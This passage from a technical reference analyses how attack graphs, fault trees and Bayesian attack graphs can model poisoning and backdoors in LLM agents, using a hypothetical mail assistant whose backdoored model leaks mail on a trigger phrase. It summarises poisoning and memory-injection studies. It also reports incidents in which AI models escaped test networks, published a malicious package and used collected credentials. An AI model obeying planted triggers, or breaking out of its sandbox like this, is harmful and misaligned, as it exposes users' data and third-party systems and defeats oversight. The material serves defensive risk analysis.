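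With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists (q = 1) raises L to about 0.76, but adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. Clarke and colleagues describe the model as a simplified hypothesis. For example, it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples can sometimes work without any clean ones.

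The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. When they asked the model unrelated questions with the same instruction, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the cheating examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

None of these experiments involved prompt injection. The language models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and in nearly all cases the researchers trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. Clean data can also weaken a poison or make no difference, as it did for Souly and colleagues. But the mail company's poisoned emails would sit among many clean emails of the same kind, which is the condition that made the effect strongest. An analyst who trained a test model on only a batch of suspicious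 examples might see nothing unusual, even if the full dataset was unsafe.

### Would larger models be safer?

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models, and the leading commercial models are far larger. The evidence on size is mixed:

- Souly and colleagues found no protection from size between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.
- Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data for four sizes of agent. The attack succeeded 47% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time at 7, 14 and 32 billion.
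- The backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues became more effective with each increase in size.
- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after later training. They planted a preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

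The kind of poison may explain the disagreement. A preference between companies has no trigger, so it can affect many ordinary answers, and ordinary training has a chance to correct it. A command that appears only after a rare trigger would hardly ever come up during that training, so there would be little chance to correct it.

A few tests used commercial models. PoisonedAlign raised the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 0.52 to 0.69 on one dataset and from 0.40 to 0.60 on the other. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both models are well behind the current frontier. This matters less for the mail company, which fine-tunes an open-weight model that may well be in the tested range.

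### Could an attacker reach the training data?

Nearly all of these experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely it is to get there through comments on public web pages. Their estimate combines the probabilities that a page has a comment section, that a comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text, and that the page passes the filters developers use to select training data.

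P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated commenting could reach that many, but the attacker would probably need more pages than this. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so moderators had no chance to delete the replacements.

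A fine-tuning dataset can be a much easier target, since the attacker could contribute to the public website the mail company used. Automatic screening might not have caught the poison. The best of the four detectors Boisvert and colleagues tried found 69% of the poisoned web records, and the rest were more than enough to plant a backdoor. The objection about access is therefore stronger for a model's original training data than for data a company adds later.

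### Real cases

People have tried to poison real AI systems. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users taught it to post abuse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make commercial models useless, although their intention is not evidence that anyone has succeeded. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) explains how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

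A confirmed case in which someone tampered with a model's training and then used the result to make a prompt injection succeed against a real victim would be much stronger evidence. No such case seems to be public. ATLAS labels Poison Training Data as "realized", but that doesn't show that the poisoning helped with a later injection.

The lack of cases is some evidence that the attack is rare, since criminals can often get what they want with ordinary prompt injections, which take less effort. But the evidence is weak, because victims could easily blame the injection alone. To find out whether a poisoned dataset had helped, an investigator would have to retrain the model without it and send the same email again.

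## Can an attack graph express the link from training to deployment?

An attack graph can express the link from training to deployment if the tampering plants a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Five short rules connect the mail company's dataset to the theft, and an ordinary AND node joins the backdoor and its trigger. Tampering that makes a model easier to fool in general is harder to represent, because it makes an attack more likely without being necessary for it. Retraining, agents that read each other's output, and accidents with no attacker cause other problems.

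### Five rules for the mail assistant

These rules are this reference's own illustration and are not part of MulVAL or ATAG, although they use the same notation.

```
1. backdoored(Model, Phrase) :-
       canWrite(Poisoner, Data),
       chose(Poisoner, Phrase),
       trainedOn(Model, Data),
       survives(Phrase, Model).

2. receives(Agent, Phrase) :-
       knows(Sender, Phrase),
       canEmail(Sender, Agent).

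3. obeys(Agent, Phrase) :-
       receives(Agent, Phrase),
       runsOn(Agent, Model),
       backdoored(Model, Phrase).

4. receives(Next, Phrase) :-
       obeys(Agent, Phrase),
       passesTo(Agent, Next).

5. leaked(Mailbox) :-
       obeys(Agent, Phrase),
       canSearch(Agent, Mailbox),
       passesTo(Agent, Next),
       canSendOutside(Next).
```

In words:

1. A model has a backdoor if someone who could write to a dataset chose a trigger phrase, the company trained the model on that dataset, and the backdoor survived any later training.
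2. An agent receives the phrase if someone who knows it can email the agent.
3. An agent obeys a message containing the phrase if the agent runs on a model with the matching backdoor.
4. An agent that obeys passes the phrase to the next agent, along with the instruction that came with it.
5. Mail leaks if an agent that obeys can search the mailbox and passes its output to an agent that can write to outsiders.

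In the mail assistant, rule 3 applies first to the reader and then to the planner. The full derivation uses twelve facts, which form a single minimal cut set, so removing any one of them would close this route. The company can look up most of them, such as which data it trained on and whether the sender can write to outside addresses. It doesn't need to know the phrase, because the analyst can enter a placeholder. It can't look up whether the backdoor survived, so that fact must be tested by experiment or assumed. Rule 4 may make the attack look easier than it is, because a real summary might leave the phrase out.

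Together, rules 1 and 3 supply the missing connection between ATAG and the MulVAL extension by Bitton and colleagues.

A fixed trigger suits an AND node because neither the backdoor nor the trigger does much without the other. For example, phishing worked only with the trigger against the Llama3 model that Chen and colleagues trained with SecAlign. Treating the backdoor as either present or absent loses very little in such cases.

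Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* defines a hidden backdoor as the same kind of switch. In simplified notation,

p(a | s) = p_mal(a | s) if T(s) = 1

p(a | s) = p_benign(a | s) if T(s) = 0

Here s is everything that can influence the agent at that moment, including its input, memory and settings, and a is what the agent does. T is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The trigger could be a phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary terms, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Rule 2 would need changes for a trigger that nobody sends, such as a date, but rule 3 would have the same form. A plain logical graph is therefore enough for a fixed trigger.

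### Other models that separate planting from triggering

Most recent work that separates the two steps is about an agent's memory rather than its weights. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models an agent's work as a series of sessions:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the record of what happened in that session, and U is the system's method for updating its memory. An attacker who gets a document into one session can influence a later one without doing anything more.

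*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent has to store the hostile content, retrieve it later and let it influence a decision. The attack fails if any stage fails, so this is another AND node. But each stage works on the previous stage's output, and the agent may have summarized or rewritten the content by then. A rule would therefore have to require that the content survive in a usable form, as rule 4 does for the phrase.

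*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured separately whether an agent stores a planted rule and whether it acts on it, using an email task similar to the mail company's. In the first session, a user asks the agent to find compliance rules and save them to memory. One of the documents it finds claims that copies of all outgoing email must go to an outside "audit monitor", which belongs to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, a user asks the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent sends mail to the attacker.

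Of 29 commercial model endpoints, 7 leaked in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more leaked in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no email because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the text and asked for it to be sent, the three models leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A graph with a single fact for "vulnerable to memory poisoning" would have marked them as safe because the first test lacked a precondition for the attack.

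The same study has a good example of an OR node, in which the agent's memory and the document collection were alternative routes to the same result. Removing the tool that recalls saved facts blocked the attack on eight of nine open-weight models. In further tests, though, three models found the original document again and rebuilt the instruction from it, leaking in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

Matsuoka's model also covers tampered weights. It describes a scenario in which many agents carry a hidden rule to destroy files and one signal activates them all. In compact form, the disaster is

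Ω = C ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P]

C combines six conditions: a hidden rule exists, it survives until needed, something activates it, the agent has the authority to act, a valuable target is within reach, and recovery fails. The other terms describe how the attack reaches enough agents:

- R_I: they installed a model or add-on that already contained the rule.
- R_S: someone planted the rule after release, for instance in shared memory.
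- R_T: the trigger reaches them.
- R_P: they pass the attack to one another.

Under the formula, scanning new models for backdoors isn't enough because it removes only R_I. To stop the attack, a defender has to remove one of the six conditions in C, or both R_T and R_P, or all three of R_I, R_S and R_P. Matsuoka calls these combinations "minimal cut sets", but in fault-tree terms they are minimal path sets.

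This is the closest published model to the attack on the mail assistant, but it starts after training has finished. The formula takes the existence of a hidden rule as given, as ATAG does with weaknesses, so no part of it corresponds to rule 1. An analyst could combine the two by using rule 1 to derive the existence of the hidden rule.

### Tampering that only changes the odds

The five rules don't work for the poisoning that Shao and colleagues tested, which made models more vulnerable to injection in general. On Llama-3, it raised attack success from 0.56 to 0.71 by their looser measure, so the poison helps the attacker but often isn't necessary.

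Suppose E means that a hostile email reaches the agent and P means that the model is poisoned. The email may work on any model, so a logical graph would include E as one route and E together with P as another. But

E ∨ (E ∧ P) = E

The poisoning disappears from the result. It also disappears from the minimal cut sets, because {E} is smaller than {E, P}. An analyst has four ways to deal with this:

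| How the analyst treats the poisoning | Clean model | Poisoned model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a requirement | Safe | Vulnerable | Hides attacks that work without it |
| As irrelevant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Hides the harm it does |
| As a requirement for a success rate above 0.6 | Safe | Vulnerable | The answer depends on the cutoff |
| As a change in probability | 0.56 | 0.71 | Someone has to measure the probabilities |

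The last option requires an extended graph, and the usual extension, a Bayesian attack graph, isn't quite enough. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard probability tables for a graph of this kind built from AND and OR nodes. An AND node has some chance of success if all its preconditions hold and no chance otherwise. If "poisoned" were one of the preconditions, the graph would give a clean model a success probability of zero instead of 0.56.

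An analyst could get around this by adding an imaginary second route that is open only when the model is poisoned. If the ordinary route works with probability 0.56, the extra one needs a probability p such that

1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − p) = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.34. The total is then right, but the graph shows two attacks where there is really one email. It is clearer to replace the standard table with one that has a separate probability for each combination of conditions. Bayesian networks allow this, although the analyst then has to fill in more numbers.

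A fixed trigger can cause the same problem. In Chen and colleagues' password test on Mistral-7B, ordinary injections already beat the defense more than half the time, and the trigger added little. An AND node suits a backdoor only when the defenses block nearly all other attacks, so the right graph structure can change when the company improves its defenses.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that early steps in attacks on running agents can also change the odds of later ones. Its chained attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 62.59% for all attacks on the two agent designs tested. Each step in a chain runs only if the one before it succeeded, so longer chains should fail more often if early steps have no other effect. The early steps may have weakened the agent's defenses, but the chained attacks may also have differed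 in other ways.

### When retraining removes a capability

If the mail company replaces its model, an attacker who had a backdoor in the old one may lose it. This conflicts with monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a capability once they have gained it.

Ammann and colleagues proposed the assumption in 2002 to keep the analysis manageable. They argued that attackers don't usually have to give up one privilege to gain another. If privileges only accumulate, a program can add each one to a list once and stop when there are no more to add. Ou and colleagues explain that this takes polynomial time because the number of possible privileges grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

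Without monotonicity, the program has to track which conditions hold at the same time, and n true-or-false conditions have up to 2ⁿ combinations. When Ou and colleagues tried Sheyner's state-based tool on a network of only 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

They also argue that many attacks that break the assumption can be treated as if they satisfied it, because they still depend on some fact about the configuration. For example, an exploit that crashes the program it attacks still depends on a flaw in that program. Retraining fits this argument less easily because it changes the configuration itself.

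Patching an ordinary server does the same thing, and the usual answer is to recalculate the graph. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) recommends this over building the changes into the graph, because success probabilities typically change over days or weeks. The mail company could also recalculate its graph whenever it retrains. Each graph would show whether the theft is possible with the current model, which is usually what the company wants to know.

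Separate graphs are less helpful for investigating an attack that lasted months. Suppose the poisoned examples arrived in March, the hostile email came in May and the company replaced its model in June. The June graph would show no route, although the theft had already happened. An ordinary AND node doesn't record order either. This is a common difficulty with agents. Zhang and colleagues observe that the order of individually legitimate actions can determine whether they do harm.

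A simple solution is to give each version of the model its own name and to attach dates to the facts about its use. It will always be true that version 1 had a backdoor and that the reader ran on version 1 in May, whatever the company does in June. Nothing on the list has to be removed, so the analysis is monotonic again. One more rule would pass a backdoor from an old version to a new one if the backdoor survived the training in between.

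A plain logical graph can represent retraining if it includes dated versions of the model. This makes the graph bigger, but it grows in proportion to the number of versions instead of doubling with each new condition. The increase is trivial for a company that has trained its model twice. The training server in Bitton and colleagues' example produces a model every hour, which would add 8,760 versions a year, so an analyst would probably want to group them.

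Replacing the model may not remove everything the attacker gained. Matsuoka points out that a hostile rule stored in an agent's memory survives a change of weights and remains until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory. If a backdoored agent had saved the attacker's instruction before June, the new model could read it in July. The graph therefore needs separate facts for the weights and the memory.

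Dated versions are less convenient when the attacker's own steps use something up. For example, staff who notice a theft may replace the model. This matters if the attacker planned to explore the mailbox first and steal from it later, but not if they needed the backdoor only once.

*SPEAR* (2025) offers an extended graph for such cases, in which each attack has preconditions, conditions it makes true and conditions it makes false. Its nodes are configurations of single machines rather than of the whole network. Ten machines with five true-or-false attributes each would give at most 10 × 2⁵ = 320 nodes, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for the whole network. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* criticizes monotonic graphs as unable to represent real situations. It instead describes attacks as rules that change the state of a system, which it presents as more scalable than model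 checking.

### Outputs that return as inputs

Agents can read what other agents have written, and this creates cycles. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime*, contrast agents with ordinary software, where developers settle the dependencies before release and no cycles form. An agent picks up documents and tools while it runs, and its own output may come back to it. In a loop they call the Viral Agent Loop, one agent reads a hostile instruction and writes it somewhere, and another agent later retrieves it. Their attacker doesn't change the model's weights, so the loop doesn't require a backdoor, but a backdoored model could easily be part of such a loop.

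The mail assistant would have a loop if the sender copied a message to an address that the reader monitors. Representing this in the rules takes one more fact, `passesTo(sender, reader)`. The phrase could then go from the reader to the planner, then to the sender and back to the reader.

Yang and colleagues argue that such cycles invalidate defenses that assume dependencies never form a cycle. MulVAL can handle them because its reasoning engine stores what it has already derived and stops when it can derive nothing new. The rules Ou and colleagues wrote for ordinary networks already contained a cycle. An attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and one who can change its files can plant a Trojan horse and gain control of the machine.

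The finished graph may still contain useless edges. If the sender got the phrase only from the reader, the sender can't be the reason the reader has it. But an edge that completes a cycle can still be useful, because the sender might also receive messages through a web form. Ou and colleagues suggest removing the reader's node and checking whether the sender could still have the phrase. If it couldn't, the edge back to the reader is useless.

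So a plain logical graph can show what an attacker could reach through a cycle. Probabilities are harder to calculate, because ordinary Bayesian calculations don't allow cycles. Earlier researchers removed edges to break the cycles, but Matthews and colleagues show that this can remove a real attack route. In their example, an attacker can infect a workstation through a malicious website, or can take over the company's web server first and use it to infect the workstation. The edge from the server to the workstation completes a cycle, but the attacker may first get into the workstation that way. Their algorithm calculates the probabilities without changing the graph.

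Neither kind of graph shows whether an attack will keep spreading. Matsuoka uses a method from the study of epidemics for this, with a table of how many agents of each type one compromised agent is expected to infect before someone removes it. In an invented example with two types of agent, the table is

B = (0.75 0.40; 0.55 0.45)

The first row means that an agent of the first type infects, on average, 0.75 others of its own type and 0.40 of the second type. The second row gives the corresponding averages for an agent of the second type. Neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, because the averages for infecting its own type (0.75 and 0.45) are both below one. But each type also infects the other, which raises the overall growth factor (the largest eigenvalue of B) to 1.092, so the attack would be expected to spread. In Matsuoka's invented figures for stronger isolation and faster removal,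 the growth factor is 0.381 and the outbreak dies out.

A loop can also run from deployment back into training, as in Boisvert and colleagues' attack through a teacher agent. If the teacher and its student were the same model at different times, an undated graph would show the model as the cause of its own backdoor. If the graph dates each version, version 1 follows the injected instructions and version 2 learns the backdoor, so the graph has no cycle.

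### Two attackers who never meet

The person who poisons a dataset and the person who later sends the hostile email can be different people who don't know each other. MulVAL's rules usually carry a single Attacker variable from one step to the next, so in effect they model one party doing everything. The five rules for the mail assistant instead use separate Poisoner and Sender variables, connected only by the phrase. This lets a plain graph represent two parties, and dated facts can represent the months between the poisoning and the email.

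The condition `knows(Sender, Phrase)` may hold for people who didn't plant the backdoor. Matsuoka warns against relying on a trigger to stay secret, because they may discover it or obtain it from someone else. If the trigger is a phrase that customers naturally use, the sender doesn't need to know that it is special, so the analyst should replace "knows" with "might write", which is true of nearly everyone. If the poisoning causes a general weakness, the later attacker needs nothing from the poisoner.

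Bayesian attack graphs are less flexible about differences between attackers. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) assumes that all attackers have the same skills and preferences. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* makes a similar assumption but suggests using different sets of probabilities for different kinds of attacker. If an expert poisoned the dataset and an amateur sent the email, the analyst would need different sets of probabilities for different parts of the same graph.

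### One model behind several agents

The reader, planner and sender all run on the same model. In the five rules, a single `backdoored` node leads to each agent through its own `runsOn` fact. A plain logical graph represents this shared dependence well, and it also shows the effect of changing only one agent. If the planner ran on an unrelated model, the trigger would not affect it, and this route to the mailbox would close. An ordinary injection might still fool the planner, but the poisoned dataset would no longer help the attacker at that step.

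The dependence can extend beyond one company. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), which covers agents that test networks for weaknesses, notes that compromising a foundation model can affect every tool built on it. The mail company's graph wouldn't show that its supplier's assistant uses the same open-weight model unless someone added the supplier to the graph.

Adding probabilities also requires care. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* assumes that exploiting a flaw on one machine doesn't change the chances of exploiting the same flaw on another. That may be reasonable for two separately managed servers, but the reader and the planner share a backdoor, so a trigger that has worked on the reader is much more likely to work on the planner. An extended graph can represent this dependence if the shared backdoor has its own node,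 but not if the analyst instead gives each agent a separate probability of being vulnerable.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage when nobody has planted or triggered anything. Matsuoka recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking abilities. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it available. In one test, fictional instructions mentioned a software package that didn't exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on a real public site. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The model then used credentials it had collected to get into more systems.

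An attack graph could have helped if an analyst had treated the model as the attacker. MulVAL takes its facts from the network's actual settings, so it would have found the open connection to the internet, whatever the prompts stated. But the model was trying to complete its assigned test, and nobody had set out to harm those 15 systems. An analyst who started by asking what an attacker would want might never have examined this setup.

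Fault trees are a better starting point because they begin with the harmful event and include any cause, deliberate or not. For this incident, the top of the tree would be "a malicious package runs on outside systems". Below it, an AND gate would join three conditions: the test network has internet access, the model publishes the package, and outside systems install it automatically. The tree could include the misunderstanding with the partner, which no attacker had to arrange, as a cause of the internet access.

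The mail company could use the same approach. Confidential mail might reach an outsider because of a backdoor, an ordinary prompt injection, or a mistake in which the planner attaches the wrong file to a reply to a customer. These are alternatives under an OR gate, and all of them depend on the sender's permission to write to outsiders. That permission is therefore in every minimal cut set, which is a strong reason to restrict it. The five rules would be one branch of this larger tree, since fault trees and logical attack graphs both use AND and OR.

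Accidental and deliberate causes still behave differently. The planner may attach the wrong file once in a thousand replies, and a mistake that causes harm doesn't make the next one more likely. But an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. A company that puts a rate for accidents and a rate for attacks in the same tree should expect the attack rate to change much faster.

A fault tree has the same weakness as Schneier's attack trees, which is that someone has to think of each cause in advance. Matsuoka describes another incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test network through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's systems. They took about 17,600 actions over five days without a person directing the individual steps, and switched to another communication channel whenever one stopped working. An analyst could have included the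 unknown flaw as a hypothetical one and seen what it would give access to. But neither an attack graph nor a fault tree would have predicted the particular route, because some of its steps depended on weaknesses in other organizations that no single analyst could have listed.

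## Where the probabilities come from

When tampering only improves an attacker's odds, an analyst has to put numbers on those odds to add it to a graph. Some researchers take the numbers from severity ratings for software flaws, and others from success rates in published attacks. Each node in a Bayesian attack graph has a table of probabilities, which the analyst has to fill in from one of these sources or by judgment. Multiplying the probabilities in the wrong way can make a fairly likely attack look almost impossible.

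### Severity ratings as probabilities

Bitton and colleagues calculate a risk for each node a in their graph:

Risk(a) = I(a) × LH(a)

I(a) is the impact of compromising whatever the node represents, and LH(a) is the likelihood that an attacker does so. For ordinary software flaws, the likelihood comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate how severe a flaw is. Version 2 of CVSS includes a rating for "access complexity", or how difficult the flaw is to exploit.

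| Access complexity | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| High | 0.35 |
| Medium | 0.61 |
| Low | 0.71 |

CVSS has other ratings for exploitability, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, but the graph already has nodes for those conditions. Facts that aren't flaws, such as a firewall setting, have a likelihood of 1. CVSS doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, so Bitton and colleagues made their own scoring system with the help of eight experts and used its rating for attack performance.

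At an AND node, the likelihoods are multiplied. At an OR node, Bitton and colleagues use the inclusion-exclusion formula, which for two routes A and B is

LH(A or B) = LH(A) + LH(B) − LH(A) × LH(B)

The subtraction corrects for cases in which both routes work, which the sum counts twice.

The values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are weights in the CVSS formula for severity and don't measure how often attackers succeed. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* also turns CVSS scores into probabilities, but acknowledges that the scores estimate a flaw's impact rather than its chance of being exploited. It defends the practice by arguing that nothing better is available, and favors using the exploitability part of the score over the whole score.

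The three classes are also too coarse to show large differences. In Chen and colleagues' phishing test on a model with SecAlign training, ordinary injections never worked and triggered ones worked 98.2% of the time. On this scale, their probabilities could differ by at most a factor of two, 0.35 against 0.71.

The formulas can also give the wrong result when two routes share a step. In the file-server graph, both routes begin at the web server. Suppose the attacker has a 0.5 chance of controlling that server, and every later step is certain to succeed. The chance of reaching the files is then 0.5. But each route has a likelihood of 0.5, so the OR formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, as if the attacker had two separate chances at the web server.

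Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability scores from a newer version, CVSS 3.1, to compare paths through their attack-defense trees. Where no known flaw resembles a step, they choose the ratings themselves and state their assumptions. They cite Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little among attacks on language models for individual scores to be of much use. They reply that whole paths differ more than single steps do. That is plausible for paths with different kinds of steps, but two paths with the same steps could still get the same score even if one runs through a model that is easy to fool and the other through a model that is hard to fool.

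### Two paths that may be level

Bitton and colleagues applied their formulas to the two main paths in their test network. In one, the attacker queries the model until an input fools it. In the other, the attacker breaks in through the website and poisons the training data.

| | Direct evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the web server | | 0.71 |
| SQL injection | | 0.61 |
| Attack on the model | 0.6 | 0.35 |
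| Likelihood (product of the above) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Poisoning has twice the impact because it can also disable the service, but it needs two more flaws. Bitton and colleagues therefore recommend closing the direct path first.

The 0.35 for the attack on the model is questionable. Bitton and colleagues rate the performance of this poisoning attack as low, and their example converts "low" to 0.35. But the equation printed in their 2021 preprint converts low performance to 0.71 and high performance to 0.35. With the printed value, the risk of the poisoning path is

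0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 ≈ 0.203

The direct path scores 0.198 with the medium rating rounded to 0.6, and 0.201 with a rating of 0.61. At 0.61, the two paths score the same, so the reason for closing the direct one first no longer applies.

The equation is probably a misprint. It looks like a copy of the equation for ordinary flaws, and it even keeps the label restricting it to them. The order of the numbers makes sense for ordinary flaws, because high complexity makes an attack less likely to succeed. But high performance should make success more likely, and the worked example treats it that way. Bitton and colleagues published a journal version in ACM Computing Surveys in 2023, and anyone reusing the equation should check it there first.

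Even if the example is right, the recommendation depends heavily on one expert-based rating. If the last step of the poisoning path has a likelihood above about 0.69, that path overtakes the direct one.

### Success rates from published attacks

ATAG uses attack success rates, which at least come from experiments on language models. Gandhi and colleagues record these rates in their database of weaknesses and use them to calculate two scores.

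The first is a score for each agent, equal to the success rate multiplied by the agent's number of connections to other agents. The number of connections is a proxy for the damage a compromised agent could do. In the mail assistant, the planner would score highest because it connects to both of the other agents. The sender would score no higher than the reader, even though the sender can write to outsiders.

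The second is a score for each path. A step's score is the product of the scores of everything it requires, and when several steps lead to the same result, ATAG keeps the highest score. (Each rule can also have its own score, taken here as 1.) This gives the correct score of 0.5 for the file-server example, but the score is too low when the routes are independent, since an attacker with two independent 0.5 chances succeeds 75% of the time.

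Multiplying the scores causes more trouble. In Gandhi and colleagues' graph of the email responder, the same kind of injection has to succeed against three agents (the orchestrator, the fetcher and the categorizer). Several later results depend on these agents, and the rules multiply in their scores again each time. As a result, the product for the data leak includes the success rate for that kind of injection seven times.

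Suppose the rate is 0.8 and everything else is certain. ATAG's rules give the path a probability of 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, while counting each agent once gives 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. But all three agents run on GPT-4o-mini, so an email that fools one may well fool the others. If it always did, the probability would be 0.8. An analyst who sorts paths by these scores could rank a path too low just because its rules count the same weakness repeatedly.

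The rates may not apply to the system under study. The sample record for Phantom, the poisoned-document attack, lists a success rate of 64% on a version of Llama 3. An analyst can infer little from that about agents that run on GPT-4o-mini.

### Tables of conditional probabilities

A Bayesian attack graph avoids the repeated counting. Each node has a table with the probability that the attacker reaches it, given which of its parents (the nodes that lead to it) the attacker has already reached. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

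p(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = p(X₁ | parents of X₁) × ... × p(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* fills the tables with two standard formulas, where pⱼ is the chance of exploiting the flaw that leads from parent j to the node.

- AND node: 0 if any parent is missing, otherwise the product of all the pⱼ.
- OR node: 0 if every parent is missing, otherwise 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ), with the product taken over the parents that the attacker has reached.

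The OR formula gives the same result as inclusion-exclusion for separate routes. The difference is that the graph considers the web server's state once and then works out what follows in each case. If the attacker controls the server, both routes are open, and if not, both are closed. The answer for the file server is therefore 0.5. (Doing this for a large graph can take a lot of computing.)

The mail assistant could have the following table for each agent's response to an email containing the trigger phrase. The 98% and the zero are both close to Chen and colleagues' results for SecAlign on Llama3-8B.

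| State of the model | Chance that the agent obeys |
|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.98 |
| Not backdoored | 0 |

The analyst also needs the chance that the model has a backdoor at all. No experiment supplies this, so assume 5% for now.

### Three agents with one model

Suppose the attacker needs all three agents to obey. Each agent, considered alone, obeys with probability

0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049

An analyst who treats the agents as independent would multiply this by itself:

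0.049³ ≈ 0.00012

That is about one chance in 8,500, which a busy company might reasonably ignore. But the agents run on the same model, so either all of them have the backdoor or none do. The 5% should enter the calculation once. If the three attempts are independent once the state of the model is fixed, the result is

0.05 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.047

This is about one chance in 21, or 400 times the result of the independent calculation. The 98% cancels out, so the ratio is exactly 1/0.05². The error grows as the backdoor becomes less likely, and at a 1% chance the independent calculation would be too low by a factor of 10,000. If only the reader and planner had to obey, as in the five rules for the mail assistant, the factor at a 5% chance would be 20.

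The same mistake overstates the chance that at least one agent obeys, which is 1 − 0.951³ ≈ 0.14 if the agents are independent but only 0.05 if they share a model. A shared model makes it less likely that any agent obeys but more likely that all of them do. This is worse for the mail company, since the theft requires every agent to obey.

The figure of 0.047 is still a simplification. An email that works on the reader may be especially likely to work on the planner, which would raise the result to at most 0.049. The reader's summary might also leave out the trigger phrase, and if that happened half the time, the result would fall by half. Both corrections are far smaller than the factor of 400.

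A Bayesian attack graph gives the higher figure of 0.047 if the backdoor has its own node, with an edge to each agent.

A graph built this way can also help after an incident. Suppose an email with an odd phrase has fooled the reader, and such emails fool a clean model 1% of the time rather than never. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has a backdoor is now

(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

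Staff who had planned to block the sender and carry on would have good reason to look at the dataset. But if odd emails fool a clean model 10% of the time, the probability of a backdoor is only 0.34. The company would need to know how often its defenses fail without a backdoor, which it could measure by testing the original open-weight model after the same defensive training.

### What an attack success rate measures

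The 0.98 and the 0 in the table are attack success rates. Using them as probabilities means assuming that a real attack would resemble the test, and it might differ in several ways.

Researchers define success differently, and Shao and colleagues' two measures gave quite different results for the same attacks on Llama-3. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates often can't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because the rates being compared measure different things or have low validity. An earlier paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, warns against comparing success rates across time. Both points count against ATAG's ranking of paths, which combines rates from three papers with results from the team's own experiments.

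A success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues' figure of 10.5% for the injected rare string is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries worked. The average rate for a single try could be anywhere from 0.33%, if only one try worked on each successful prompt, to 10.5%, if all 32 did. An analyst who copied 10.5% into a graph as the chance that one email succeeds could overstate that chance by a factor of up to 32.

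Converting between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for many requires knowing how the attempts are related. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The table compares these rates with those for independent attempts and for the mail assistant's reader, which has almost the same rate for one attempt.

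| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at 4.7% each | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
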